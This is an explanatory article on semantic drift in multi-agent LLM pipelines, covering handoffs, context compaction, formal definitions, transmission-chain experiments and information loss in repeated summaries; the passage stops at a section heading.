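# Semantic drift in multi-agent pipelines: how meaning changes across handoffs and how the change can be detected

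## Handoffs and what counts as a change of meaning

Semantic drift in a multi-agent pipeline is a difference between what the original message means for the task and what the last agent takes it to mean. Agents that share a long task pass it along in messages, notes and summaries, and the next agent often sees nothing else. Each text can look reasonable on its own, yet the last agent can still end up with a different job, or different facts, from those in the first message. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which Cemri and colleagues attributed a large share of failed multi-agent runs to what agents lose or misread in handoffs.

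### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a role, instructions and usually some tools, such as web search or a code editor, and lets it act on a task over several steps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents more briefly in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

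In a pipeline, the output of one agent becomes the input of the next. Anthropic built a pipeline that writes web applications. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application and reports bugs. The agents communicate through files. One agent writes a file, and another reads it and replies in the same file or a new one.

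A handoff is the point where work continues from a written message instead of the full history. Each handoff in a chain is a hop, and the full history of what the agents wrote, did and observed is the record. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, uses the word "handoff" more broadly, for any case where one agent delegates a task to another. By default, the new agent sees the entire conversation so far. A shorter text replaces the record only if developers add a filter that removes parts of the history or use an option that condenses it into a single summary message. With the default setting, nothing is lost in the handoff, but the second agent can still misread what it receives.

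Developers have several reasons not to pass everything from one agent to the next. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's recall of that text gets worse well before the window is full. Anthropic calls this effect context rot and attributes it partly to the architecture, in which every token can attend to every other, so ten times as much text has a hundred times as many pairs to relate. Cost is another reason. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept that showing every intermediate product to every downstream agent could reduce drift, but advise against it because token use would rise substantially.

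Developers also keep handoffs short so that the lead agent can concentrate on combining results. In the designs that Anthropic describes, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens to explore a question and then return a summary of often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The lead agent never sees the searches, the dead ends or the passages that the sub-agent considered and rejected, so it works from a tenth of the material or less, selected by the sub-agent.

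The agent that writes the message chooses what to keep without knowing what the next agent will need. In the mathematical model in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the agent commits to the shortened text before the next query arrives, so the shortening cannot depend on the query. Engineers face the same problem. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the usual ways of shortening a history as irreversible decisions about what to keep. The system it presents stores the whole session in a log outside the context window, from which the agent can fetch earlier events. The log helps with a missing detail only if something prompts the agent to check it.

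### Handing over to oneself

A single agent on a long task also performs handoffs. When its context window is nearly full, the surrounding software has the model summarize its history, deletes most of that history, and lets the agent continue from the summary, a process called compaction. GitHub warns users of its Copilot command-line tool that a very specific detail from much earlier in a session may be unavailable after compaction.

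Developers literally describe this step as a handoff in their prompts. OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a prompt, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), that requests "a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". The continuing model then receives the summary with a preface attributing it to "another language model". The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work across compactions, likewise requests a summary "for another agent". In the experiments of *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), by contrast, the successor is told that the summary was "written by you before a context reset". The label may well affect how far the successor trusts the summary, but it doesn't change the information available to the successor.

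Anthropic distinguishes compaction from a context reset, in which a fresh agent starts from a structured handoff file. It did so because an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it treated as its context limit, and compaction alone did not fix this. For preserving meaning, the distinction matters less than which text survives word for word. After a compaction, *RECAP* keeps the original task prompt and the most recent action with its result, and removes everything else, including the previous summary. An agent built that way can reread the user's request in the original words, but it loses any condition it discovered halfway through unless the new summary includes it or the agent can look it up again. In a pipeline of separate agents, even the user's request may reach an agent only in another agent's words.

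### A formal definition

Huang and colleagues define semantic drift mathematically. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of possible messages and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of possible meanings. An intended interpreter $\phi$ assigns to each message the meaning it should have, given the task or the facts. The actual reading by agent $i$ is $\hat{\phi}_i(\cdot\,; h_{i,t})$, where $h_{i,t}$ is that agent's history up to time $t$: what it has observed, received and done. The history is in the formula because the same words can lead two agents with different histories to different readings. A misinterpretation is a mismatch at one step:

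$$\hat{\phi}_i(m_t; h_{i,t}) \neq \phi(m_t)$$

Drift concerns a whole chain of messages $m_0 \rightarrow m_1 \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow m_K$. It is present when

$$D\big(\phi(m_0),\; \hat{\phi}_{i_K}(m_K; h_{i_K,K})\big) > 0$$

Here $m_0$ is the first message, $m_K$ is the last, and $i_K$ is the agent that reads the last one. $D$ is a divergence, a non-negative number that grows as two meanings get further apart. The test is whether what the last agent understood differs from what the first message was supposed to mean.

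The formula compares only the two ends of the chain. If the second agent misreads a message and the third happens to restore the original sense, the chain contains a misinterpretation but no drift. Drift can also occur without any misinterpretation. Every agent may read its input correctly while one of them writes a weaker version of it, so the last agent correctly understands a message that no longer means what the first message meant. Huang and colleagues also describe interpretation errors as compounding along the chain, but that is a claim about how pipelines behave, and the inequality can hold without it.

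Most of the difficulty is in choosing $D$, which the definition leaves open apart from suggesting "any task-consistent discrepancy". $D$ has to ignore differences that cannot affect the task, and somebody has to decide which differences those are. In one run, the planner in Anthropic's application-building pipeline turned a single-sentence request for a game maker into a specification with 16 features. If $D$ counted every added detail as a divergence, this would be a large drift, even though the developer had asked the planner to be ambitious about scope. Similarly, a summary that drops nine tenths of a search log may have a divergence of zero if the next step needs only the answer.

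Without that restriction, the term would cover almost everything. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes communication as a mapping from a model's internal state to a string of words. Many different states map to the same string, so a receiver will almost never recover the sender's exact state from it. This argument is based on the structure of language models, not on measurements, but it seems plausible. However, agents rarely need the sender's exact state. A receiver that reconstructs it imperfectly and still does the right thing has not drifted in the sense of Huang and colleagues.

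Two further problems remain even when everyone agrees on the task. First, defining an intended interpreter $\phi$ assumes that the first message had one definite meaning, and many real requests don't. Second, nobody can observe $\hat{\phi}$ directly, so a developer has to infer an agent's reading from what it writes and does. In their experiment with advertising copy, for example, Huang and colleagues had a language model compare the final text with the source.

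### Five changes to one message

Suppose a hardware team sends an invented message to a coordinating agent, which then briefs another agent that writes the product page:

> Battery life may reach 15 hours in lab tests. Do not publish the figure until Legal approves it.

The message is the source, the text used to judge whether later versions are faithful. Its first sentence contains a hedge, "may", which marks the claim as uncertain. Its second sentence is a constraint, which forbids an action until a condition is met. Five things can happen to the message as agents pass it on.

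| Change | What reaches the writing agent | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Detail lost | "Battery life may reach 15 hours. Do not publish the figure until Legal approves it." | After approval, the page presents a laboratory number as everyday battery life |
| Detail added | "Battery life may reach 15 hours in lab tests with video playing. Do not publish the figure until Legal approves it." | The page names a test condition that nobody reported |
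| Claim made more certain | "Battery life reaches 15 hours in lab tests. Do not publish the figure until Legal approves it." | A possible maximum turns into an established result |
| Constraint weakened | "Battery life may reach 15 hours in lab tests. Ideally, Legal should see the figure before it goes out." | The agent publishes without approval |
| Word taken in another sense | The original wording, unchanged | The agent takes "figure" to mean a chart, leaves out the chart and prints the number |

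Another version reads, "In the lab, the battery may last as long as 15 hours. Until Legal signs off, keep that number out of anything we publish." It uses almost none of the source's phrases but keeps the number, its origin, the uncertainty and the ban, so the meaning is the same for the writing agent. The more certain version in the table does change the meaning, although it differs from the source by only one deleted word and one verb ending.

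Whether an omission counts as drift also depends on the task. An agent that only books laboratory time for the next battery test could lose the whole second sentence without consequence. The direction of an error can matter too. If the writing agent took the message to require approval from the chief executive as well as from Legal, the page would come out late. If it took the approval to be optional, the company might publish a claim it cannot support. Both errors are drift, but the definition does not require $D$ to treat them alike, so a company that cares more about the second can give it more weight.

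The categories partly overlap. Dropping "may" removes a word and also makes the claim more certain, and dropping "in lab tests" makes the claim broader as well as less detailed. They are still worth separating because a message can keep its meaning in one respect and lose it in another. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of simulated business workflows, one scenario starts with a manager's message and ends with an email to a customer. At the first hop, 137 of the 146 summaries that the researchers assessed had dropped the manager's hedge. The rate of scope changes stayed between 0 and 3.3% at every hop. A check of content alone would have passed nearly all of the first-hop summaries.

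Researchers also classify these changes in other ways. Huang and colleagues sort the changes in their advertising texts into omission, exaggeration, misrepresentation and fabrication. These categories suit product claims, but there is no separate one for an instruction that loses its force or for an unchanged text that its reader understands differently. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for compaction, starts from what a successor needs and lists, among other things, factual content, epistemic status (how well established a claim is), open hypotheses and verification obligations. The two-sentence battery message contains at least three of these. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives a programming example of the weakened constraint. A limit on which files a coding agent may remove, "do not delete outside auth", becomes "clean up irrelevant files",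 which invites the agent to delete things.

### Errors, abandoned goals and changing models

A factual error is a mismatch with the world, whereas drift is a mismatch with the source. If the laboratory measured 12 hours and the hardware team typed 15, a pipeline that delivers 15 to the last agent has propagated an error without drift. An agent that turns "may reach" into "reaches" has caused drift even if the battery later proves to last 15 hours every time. A single mistake can be both, as when an agent copies 15 as 50. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures hallucination (false or unsupported statements) and semantic drift separately between consecutive agents, and finds that hallucination rises with drift. This would be expected if altered messages lead to false statements, but a correlation doesn't show which comes first. *G2CP* (2026), which proposes replacing free text between agents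 with operations on a graph, merges the two by illustrating "semantic drift" with hallucination rates that compound along a chain.

An agent can also understand its task correctly and stop pursuing it. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, call this goal drift and define it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In one of their examples, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs, but the agent then runs three more searches on the same film. In another, a verifying agent keeps rejecting answers that already satisfy the task. Both can happen without any message changing its meaning. Asking an agent to restate its assignment can help distinguish goal drift from semantic drift. A correct restatement alongside unrelated work suggests goal drift, while a wrong restatement that matches the agent's work suggests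 semantic drift. The test can fail because an agent can restate a task correctly and still misapply a word in it.

The term "semantic drift" does not settle what counts as a change of meaning. *Mimosa Framework* (2026) uses it for an agent's progressive departure from its initial objective, while noting that this is usually called goal drift. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) uses it for outputs that gradually diverge from the original intent of a task, as when a financial analysis agent shifts from the language of risk to the language of opportunity.

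Engineers have long monitored machine-learning systems for data drift, in which incoming data stop resembling the data a model was built on, and for declining model performance. Both checks compare data or performance over time. Rath adapts this approach to agents with a stability index that combines 12 measures and uses an agent's first 20 interactions as the baseline, though the results come entirely from simulated workflows. One measure compares an agent's outputs for equivalent inputs at different times. An agent that had deleted the word "may" from every message since its first day would do well on that measure, because its behaviour never changed. Semantic drift can occur entirely within a single run, between a message sent at nine o'clock and a product page published at ten, even if the models and data stay the same.

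## What happens to a text that is rewritten many times

The simplest way to study how a text changes over many hops is a transmission chain, in which each participant reads the previous version and writes a new one, as in the children's game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) credits the design to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who described it in his 1932 book *Remembering*. Bartlett had English readers pass on stories from memory, including "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale full of things that made little sense to them. Details disappeared within a few retellings, and the rest moved towards what the tellers already expected, so that canoes became boats and a seal hunt became a fishing trip.

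Forgetting explains much of the lost detail in Bartlett's chains. It is a poor explanation for losses in a chain of agents, because a language model has the previous version in its context window while it writes. Expectations could still affect the text, and one theory predicts how large that effect should be.

### Iterated learning

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where a chain of this kind ends up. They wanted to explain how languages change over generations, but the mathematics applies to any message whose reader has to infer a meaning from it. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every possible meaning a probability before any message arrives. After reading a message $d$, the learner updates the probability of each meaning $h$ by Bayes' rule:

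$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The learner then picks a meaning at random, weighted by the updated probabilities, and produces a new message from it. The next learner sees only that message, so the source affects the chain directly only at the start, while the prior affects it at every hop. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, for almost any such chain, the probability that a learner holds a given meaning approaches that meaning's prior probability as the chain grows, whatever the chain started with.

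They suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a meaning. For a language model, the prior would include everything that makes one reading come more easily than another, including its training data and assigned role.

Suppose a support team calls a ticket "closed" when it hides the ticket from customers, while most companies use the word for solved tickets. Each agent in the team's pipeline assigns a prior of 0.8 to the usual meaning and 0.2 to the team's. When an agent writes a note for the next one, there is a 90% chance that the note indicates the meaning the writer holds and a 10% chance that it indicates the other.

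The chain starts with an agent that holds the team's unusual meaning. If its note points the right way, the reader's probability for the unusual meaning is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.692$$

If the note is wrong, the same calculation gives 0.027. The second agent therefore holds the unusual meaning with probability $0.9 \times 0.692 + 0.1 \times 0.027 \approx 0.63$. Although the note is 90% reliable, the second agent is right only 63% of the time because its expectations sometimes outweigh a correct note.

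An agent with the unusual meaning thus has a 37% chance of being followed by one with the usual meaning. In the other direction the chance is only 9%. Subtracting the two unrounded chances from 1 leaves 0.532, the factor by which the starting point's remaining influence shrinks at each hop. After $n$ hops, the probability of still holding the unusual meaning is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.532^n$$

After five hops, the chance that an unusual meaning survives is 23%, close to its prior of 20%. A chain that starts from the usual meaning is much more likely to keep it, with a chance of 91% after one hop and 81% after five. A developer who tested this pipeline only on ordinary messages would find it fairly reliable, because the loss falls mainly on messages with unusual meanings, which are often the ones people bother to write down.

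The table shows how the chance of keeping the unusual meaning depends on the quality of the notes and on how readers choose.

| Hops | Notes correct 90% of the time | Notes correct 99% of the time | Notes correct 90% of the time, readers always pick the likelier meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 43% | 91% | 82% |
| 5 | 23% | 79% | 66% |
| 10 | 20% | 63% | 55% |
| Long run | 20% | 20% | 50% |

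Better notes slow the drift but don't change the meaning the chain eventually reaches. When notes are correct 99% of the time, a five-hop pipeline keeps the unusual meaning in about four out of five runs, which may be good enough.

People behave roughly as the theory predicts. In an experiment by Kalish (2007), each participant used the previous participant's answers to learn how one quantity depends on another. Along these chains, the answers converged on a result that reflected the participants' biases.

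### Where agents break the assumptions

The proof assumes that learners sample from their beliefs, share one prior and see only the last message. Language-model agents can break all three assumptions.

The last column of the table shows what happens when learners always choose the most probable meaning instead of sampling, a case Griffiths and Kalish also analyzed. In the ticket example, a single note is strong enough evidence to outweigh the prior, so these readers always believe what they read. The meaning changes only when a note is wrong, and mistakes are equally likely in either direction, so the chain settles at 50/50. The unusual meaning survives this often only if the notes are clear. If more than 20% of the notes were wrong, every reader would choose the usual meaning regardless of the note, and the unusual meaning would be gone after one hop. If half of the notes fitted both meanings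 equally well, the chain would settle on the usual meaning 92% of the time, which is higher than its prior probability. A language model follows neither rule exactly. Its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words, presumably moves it from one towards the other.

Agents in a pipeline often don't share a prior either. A developer may use different models for different steps, and even copies of one model have different roles and instructions. A chain that mixes legal reviewers with marketing writers has no single set of expectations for the text to drift toward. Perez and colleagues also doubt that language models have priors the way people do, and prefer to measure directly where the texts end up.

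Many agents can also see more than the last message, such as the user's original request or a source file they can open with a tool. This evidence hasn't passed through the chain, so the outcome no longer depends only on the prior. The theory then applies mainly to information that an agent learned along the way and nobody stored.

Agents can copy the sentence they received, which gives them an advantage over the learners in the theory, who must write a new message from the meaning they inferred. When messages contain no errors or ambiguity, the factor of 0.532 becomes 1 and the original meaning persists forever. Verbatim copying removes the errors but not any ambiguity in the sentence.

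A weaker result needs no assumptions about beliefs at all. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, treat each rewrite as a random step that depends only on the current text. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the probabilities of the texts that two different sources could have led to so far, and let $P$ be one more rewriting step with a fixed model and prompt. Then

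$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(XP \parallel YP) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(X \parallel Y)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily the two sets of texts can be told apart. A further rewrite can preserve or reduce the difference between two sources, but never increase it. Once a chain has turned "Legal must approve" and "Legal may comment" into the same sentence, a later agent that sees only that sentence can only guess which one the source contained. The inequality doesn't determine how fast the difference shrinks or whether it reaches zero, so both questions need experiments.

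### Facts lost in translation and rephrasing

In most of the chains in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a model translated an English text into another language and back 100 times, each time starting from the previous result. The study used 450 passages of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To score factuality, the researchers split each new English version into single claims and had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check every claim against the original.

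One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off at a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the version produced after ten round trips through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock came loose from it. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that ended in an explosion. The number 50,000 appears in every version the researchers print, so a check for missing numbers would have passed them all, even though the number changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to a compensation payment.

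The choice of language made a large difference. On the news texts, factuality fell on average more than four times as fast through Thai as through French with Llama, and more than five times as fast with Mistral. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training. Few pipelines translate into Thai, but agents do turn prose into tickets, tables and code comments and back again. It seems plausible that a format the model handles badly would also distort meaning more, although the experiment did not test this.

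They also tried more complicated chains. In one, each round translated the text through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, then back into English. After ten rounds, the original supported only 5.4% of the claims in the text. They take this as a sign that complexity speeds up the loss, but those ten rounds contain 50 translations, and a simpler chain with three translations per round reached 6.3% after 30 translations. The extra languages may have done little beyond adding more rewrites.

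Mixing models had no consistent effect. When text was translated through French, Llama and Mistral together did slightly worse than either alone. Through Thai, the mixture did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. Adding a third model, Gemma, slightly slowed the loss in translation but made it worse in rephrasing. These results give developers no reason to avoid using several models in one pipeline, but a weaker model is likely to determine how much is lost at the steps it handles.

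Mohamed and colleagues tested rephrasing, which is closer to what agents do with each other's messages. They had models repeatedly rephrase 30 news texts and told them to keep the full meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the original. Factuality fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

Lower temperatures and stricter prompts both reduced the damage in tests with Llama on 30 news texts. At a temperature close to zero, factuality in the French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. At a temperature of 1.0, it fell fastest and kept falling. The least restrictive prompt only asked for a translation, the standard one asked the model to preserve all the original meaning, and the strictest one also told it not to add, omit or modify any detail. The main experiments used the standard prompt and still showed large losses.

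These models date from 2023 and 2024, have seven to nine billion parameters, and are far weaker than the ones developers now use for agents, so the sizes of the losses probably don't carry over. The effect of temperature is more likely to carry over because it follows from how sampling works. At a higher temperature, a model picks less likely words more often, and the next rewrite starts from a text that contains them.

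### What the texts move towards

Perez and colleagues looked for movement towards particular values, as in Bartlett's stories, rather than the scatter in all directions that random loss of information alone would produce. They ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 human-written texts, repeating each chain five times. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning in a third of the chains, to take inspiration from it in another third, and to continue it in the rest. At each step, the researchers measured the text's toxicity, positivity, length and reading difficulty.

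For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0$$

The slope $s$ shows how much of the initial difference between texts survives. If the slope is 0, all texts are expected to end at the same value wherever they began. If it lies between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly leads to a fixed value, $I/(1-s)$, called an attractor. The attractor's strength is defined as $1-s$.

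They found an attractor in every combination of model, task and property, but the strengths varied a lot. Toxicity had the strongest attractor, and texts quickly lost rude or disrespectful language. Attractors were strongest when models were told to continue the text and weakest when they were told to rephrase it. Rephrasing left the mix of positive and negative texts much as it was. The attractors also differed between models. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer.

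The result of a single rewrite did not reliably predict the result of the whole chain. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. A developer who compares models by their first output could therefore choose the wrong one for a long chain.

However, none of the four properties measures meaning. A note can become shorter and harder to read without changing what the next agent has to do. These results support the idea that the style of a chain drifts towards a model's habits, but they don't show whether its content does too.

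*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) tracked content through 100 chains of 100 steps each, using a much newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. The source was an invented 195-word news article about the renovation of three libraries, in which the researchers had marked 26 pieces of information. Each agent received a text with the instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent".

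On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces reached the end, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the chains stayed at around nine pieces. The name of the city survived in every chain, and the vote count survived in 30%. Quotations, percentages and words that marked uncertainty had half-lives of only one to three steps. A final instruction to write the message for a human reader restored almost nothing, as expected from the inequality for rewriting chains.

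In another of their tests, the source described three views on how organizations should manage access to personal data and attributed each to people who hold it. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views survived on average. The source also included the statement that every approach has its costs, and 59% of the final texts kept it. The share of words such as "framework" and "pillars" rose by 74%, and numbered lists appeared although the source had none. The model had turned a disagreement between people into a scheme for understanding an issue. Differences in how certain texts sounded also shrank, as ten texts that ranged from very tentative to extremely assertive all ended at nearly the same moderate level.

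Very different sources converge on similar content, which is the best evidence here that a recent model's habits affect content as well as style. The result doesn't show that faithful rewriting has this effect. Each agent was told to give the important parts, so it could reasonably drop material and return a short text. A strong model told to keep everything might lose far less.

### Paraphrases that repeat

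If a chain of rewrites is drawn towards certain texts, it may reach them and stop changing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds and found that the results began to alternate. Each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier more than the one it was paraphrased from. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, a sentence about the United States Senate alternated between a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority" and a "protection" against "overpowering the minority".

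The researchers measured how closely each version repeated the one from two rounds before, with a score of 1 meaning that every version was an exact repeat. The score was 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.60 for Llama3-70B. Their explanation is that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is usually a good paraphrase of B, so the model can follow the instruction by returning to the earlier version. Translation and polishing, which a model can also reverse, led to similar cycles. When the researchers required each version to differ from the previous two, the text cycled through three versions.

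The cycles were hard to break. They persisted even when each prompt was chosen at random from a set of four, or when the rewriting rotated among four models. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73. A prompt requiring more varied grammar lowered it from 0.80 to 0.67, but versions two rounds apart were still much more alike than a text and its direct paraphrase.

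However, the procedure probably made repetition more likely than it would be in practice, because at each round Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable one. Geng and colleagues compared that kind of choice with ordinary sampling. When the model always took the most probable next word, chains soon fell into a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When GPT-4o-mini sampled at a temperature of 0.7, only 5 to 11% of chains had settled on three or fewer sentences by the last 50 of 500 steps, and 66 to 76% were still producing sentences new to the chain.

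The two results are more compatible than they seem. Geng and colleagues counted any change of wording as a new sentence, and they found that a typical sampled chain kept leaving and returning to a core of about ten sentences. A chain can therefore produce many new wordings while staying close to a small set of sentences. This may also be true of newer models, since some sentences still came back when the researchers alternated GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from 2026.

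A cycle is a fairly good sign, because a chain that only switches between "begin" and "start" has stopped losing meaning. Wang and colleagues also report that models with stronger cycles tended to preserve more of the original meaning. But meaning can be lost before the cycle begins. The Senate sentence originally described senators "steamrolling the opposition". By the time the wording settled, the opposition had become the minority and steamrolling had become dominating, and later rounds repeated that version. Agreement between late versions is therefore weak evidence that they match the source.

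### Whether the prompt asks for fidelity

Experiments on chains differ in how quickly meaning is lost, partly because their prompts give the agents different instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, includes a direct test of this, based on an earlier telephone game by Liu and colleagues. The original prompt instructed 15 agents to pass a message along in their own words "as accurately as possible".

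The auditors ran the chain with the instruction to be accurate, without it, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. They measured fidelity by embedding similarity, a score of how close two texts are when a model turns each into a list of numbers. Fidelity fell significantly faster without the instruction to be accurate. The auditors found no statistically significant difference between agents given no instruction and agents told to be inaccurate. They conclude that the high fidelity in the original study came from its prompt and was not a natural property of the agents.

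The first of these findings is well supported (p < 0.0001). The second is weaker than it sounds, because the test did not detect a difference (p = 0.079) but also did not show that there was none. Embedding similarity is also an imprecise measure of fidelity. In the library chains of Ghafouri and Ferrara, it was still about 0.78 after two thirds of the marked information had disappeared. Two chains could therefore have similar scores and differ considerably in the facts they keep.

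The auditors object to the instruction because they want to know how agents behave when nobody steers them. A developer has no such objection, so if four words in a prompt slow the loss of meaning, they are worth including. The finding is consistent with Mohamed and colleagues' results with stricter translation prompts and with the weaker attractors that Perez and colleagues found under the rephrasing instruction. The effect has the same direction in three different designs, so its direction is fairly secure, but its size in a current pipeline is unknown.

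Many handoff prompts instruct the agent to brief a colleague, report progress or pass on the main points, without requiring fidelity. These instructions are close to the one under which the library article lost two thirds of its information. Each agent in such a pipeline will probably decide for itself what matters, so a developer should not rely on results from chains whose agents were told to be accurate. Likewise, the losses in the library chains are weak evidence about a pipeline in which every agent is told to preserve all conditions and figures.

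Asking agents for fidelity has limits. An agent can only be faithful to what it receives, so if one agent works without the instruction, it may drop a condition that later agents cannot restore, however careful they are. The instruction can also conflict with an agent's job. A planner that has to expand one sentence into a specification must add details, and a general request for accuracy doesn't identify which parts of the sentence it must leave unchanged. Naming those parts, or passing the original sentence along with the specification, gives the next agent some text that the planner has not changed.

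Real pipelines rarely have 100 hops, so the early hops in these experiments are more relevant than the alarming final texts. The library chains lost most of their information in the first 20 steps, and many quotations and percentages in the first three. The ticket example drops from certainty to 63% at the first hop. A developer can test a pipeline of four or five agents by running it on the same unusual message with and without an instruction to preserve the message, then comparing what the last agent receives.

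## Summaries written from earlier summaries

In a rewriting chain, each agent only has to keep a finished text intact. A working agent's history keeps growing, so each new summary has to cover the previous summary and everything that has happened since. The software around the agent could have the model reread the full record each time, but it rarely does, and a good part of the loss seems to result from this.

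### How an agent compacts its history

Most coding agents count the tokens in the context after each turn and compact the context once the count passes a threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90 to 95% of the window. The rest of the window leaves the model room to write a summary after reading the whole history. At that point the software adds a message asking the model to summarize everything above. The summary has to be much shorter than the history, or the window would soon fill up again. The software then opens a fresh context with the developer's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. The old history may stay on disk, but the model no longer sees it.

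The model decides what to keep within the length limit. The Codex prompt in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* asks for progress and key decisions, constraints and preferences, next steps, and any critical data. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts and finds that most ask for decisions and next steps. A model that lists next steps is predicting how the work will go, and it will tend to keep the facts that support those steps. If that plan fails, the summary may no longer contain the facts that pointed to a different one.

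When the context window fills again, the model has to summarize a history that begins with its own earlier summary. The compaction module of the open-source agent OpenClaw, which *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reproduces, has one prompt for writing the first summary and another for merging new turns into the existing one. *Context Compaction Theory* lists Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor as agents whose later compactions build on earlier summaries. Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

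Systems build on the last summary because summarizing the full history before every query would be too expensive. In an example from *Context Compaction Theory*, Claude Fable 5 condenses a session's history from 800,000 tokens to 100,000. At July 2026 prices, reading the history costs $8 and writing the summary costs $5, and the writing takes about 26 minutes.

But a developer needs a new summary only when the window fills, not before every query, and few summaries are that long. At the same prices, a 2,000-token summary of the same history would cost $8.10 and take about half a minute to write. The more serious obstacle is that the record soon outgrows the window and can't be processed in a single call.

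### What a summary cannot recover

Compaction can turn two different histories into the same summary. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KVMEM* that the lost detail may look unimportant at the time and become critical later. Suppose a data import fails in two sessions, once on a server with 8 GB of memory and once on a server with 16 GB. Both summaries read "the import fails; next, fix the parser". The missing memory size doesn't matter if the parser is at fault, but if the cause turns out to be memory, the agent cannot tell from the summary which server it was using. Longer summaries make this problem rarer, but any method that discards information can still give different histories the same summary.

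Information theory has a general result about this. Let $S$ be the source and $M_n$ the message after $n$ hops. The mutual information $I(S;M_n)$ measures, in bits, how much a reader of the message learns about the source. If each writer sees only the previous message, then

$$I(S;M_n) \le I(S;M_{n-1})$$

By the data-processing inequality, a message that depends on the source only through an earlier message cannot contain more information about the source than the earlier message did.

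For example, suppose there are four servers in Europe and four in Asia, and one of the eight is faulty, with each equally likely to be the one. Identifying the faulty server takes 3 bits. A note that gives only the region, Europe, keeps 1 bit. If the next agent guesses a specific European server and names it in its own note, that note looks more precise but still carries only 1 bit, and the guess is wrong three times out of four.

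The inequality bounds information and doesn't measure usefulness. A zip archive of the record loses no information, but a language model could do almost nothing with it as text. A sentence that states a rule keeps only a tiny part of the information in the observations behind it, but may be all the next agent needs. Like the inequality for rewriting chains, this one gives no rate of loss.

A later agent can recover details missing from a summary if it can learn about the source in some other way, for instance by rereading the record or repeating an observation. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, tested the effect of keeping the source available with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which read a long document in chunks and then had to recall twelve facts from it. When the model repeatedly replaced its working memory with a summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of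 the facts, depending on how often it did so. When the software kept all the chunks and fetched the relevant ones for the final questions, recall stayed near 95%.

Recall from summaries was lowest when compaction was most frequent, which fits the idea that losses add up. But recall was poor at every frequency tested, so the results are better evidence for keeping an archive than for the paper's prediction that errors grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions. A stronger model would probably also write better summaries.

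### How short a summary can be

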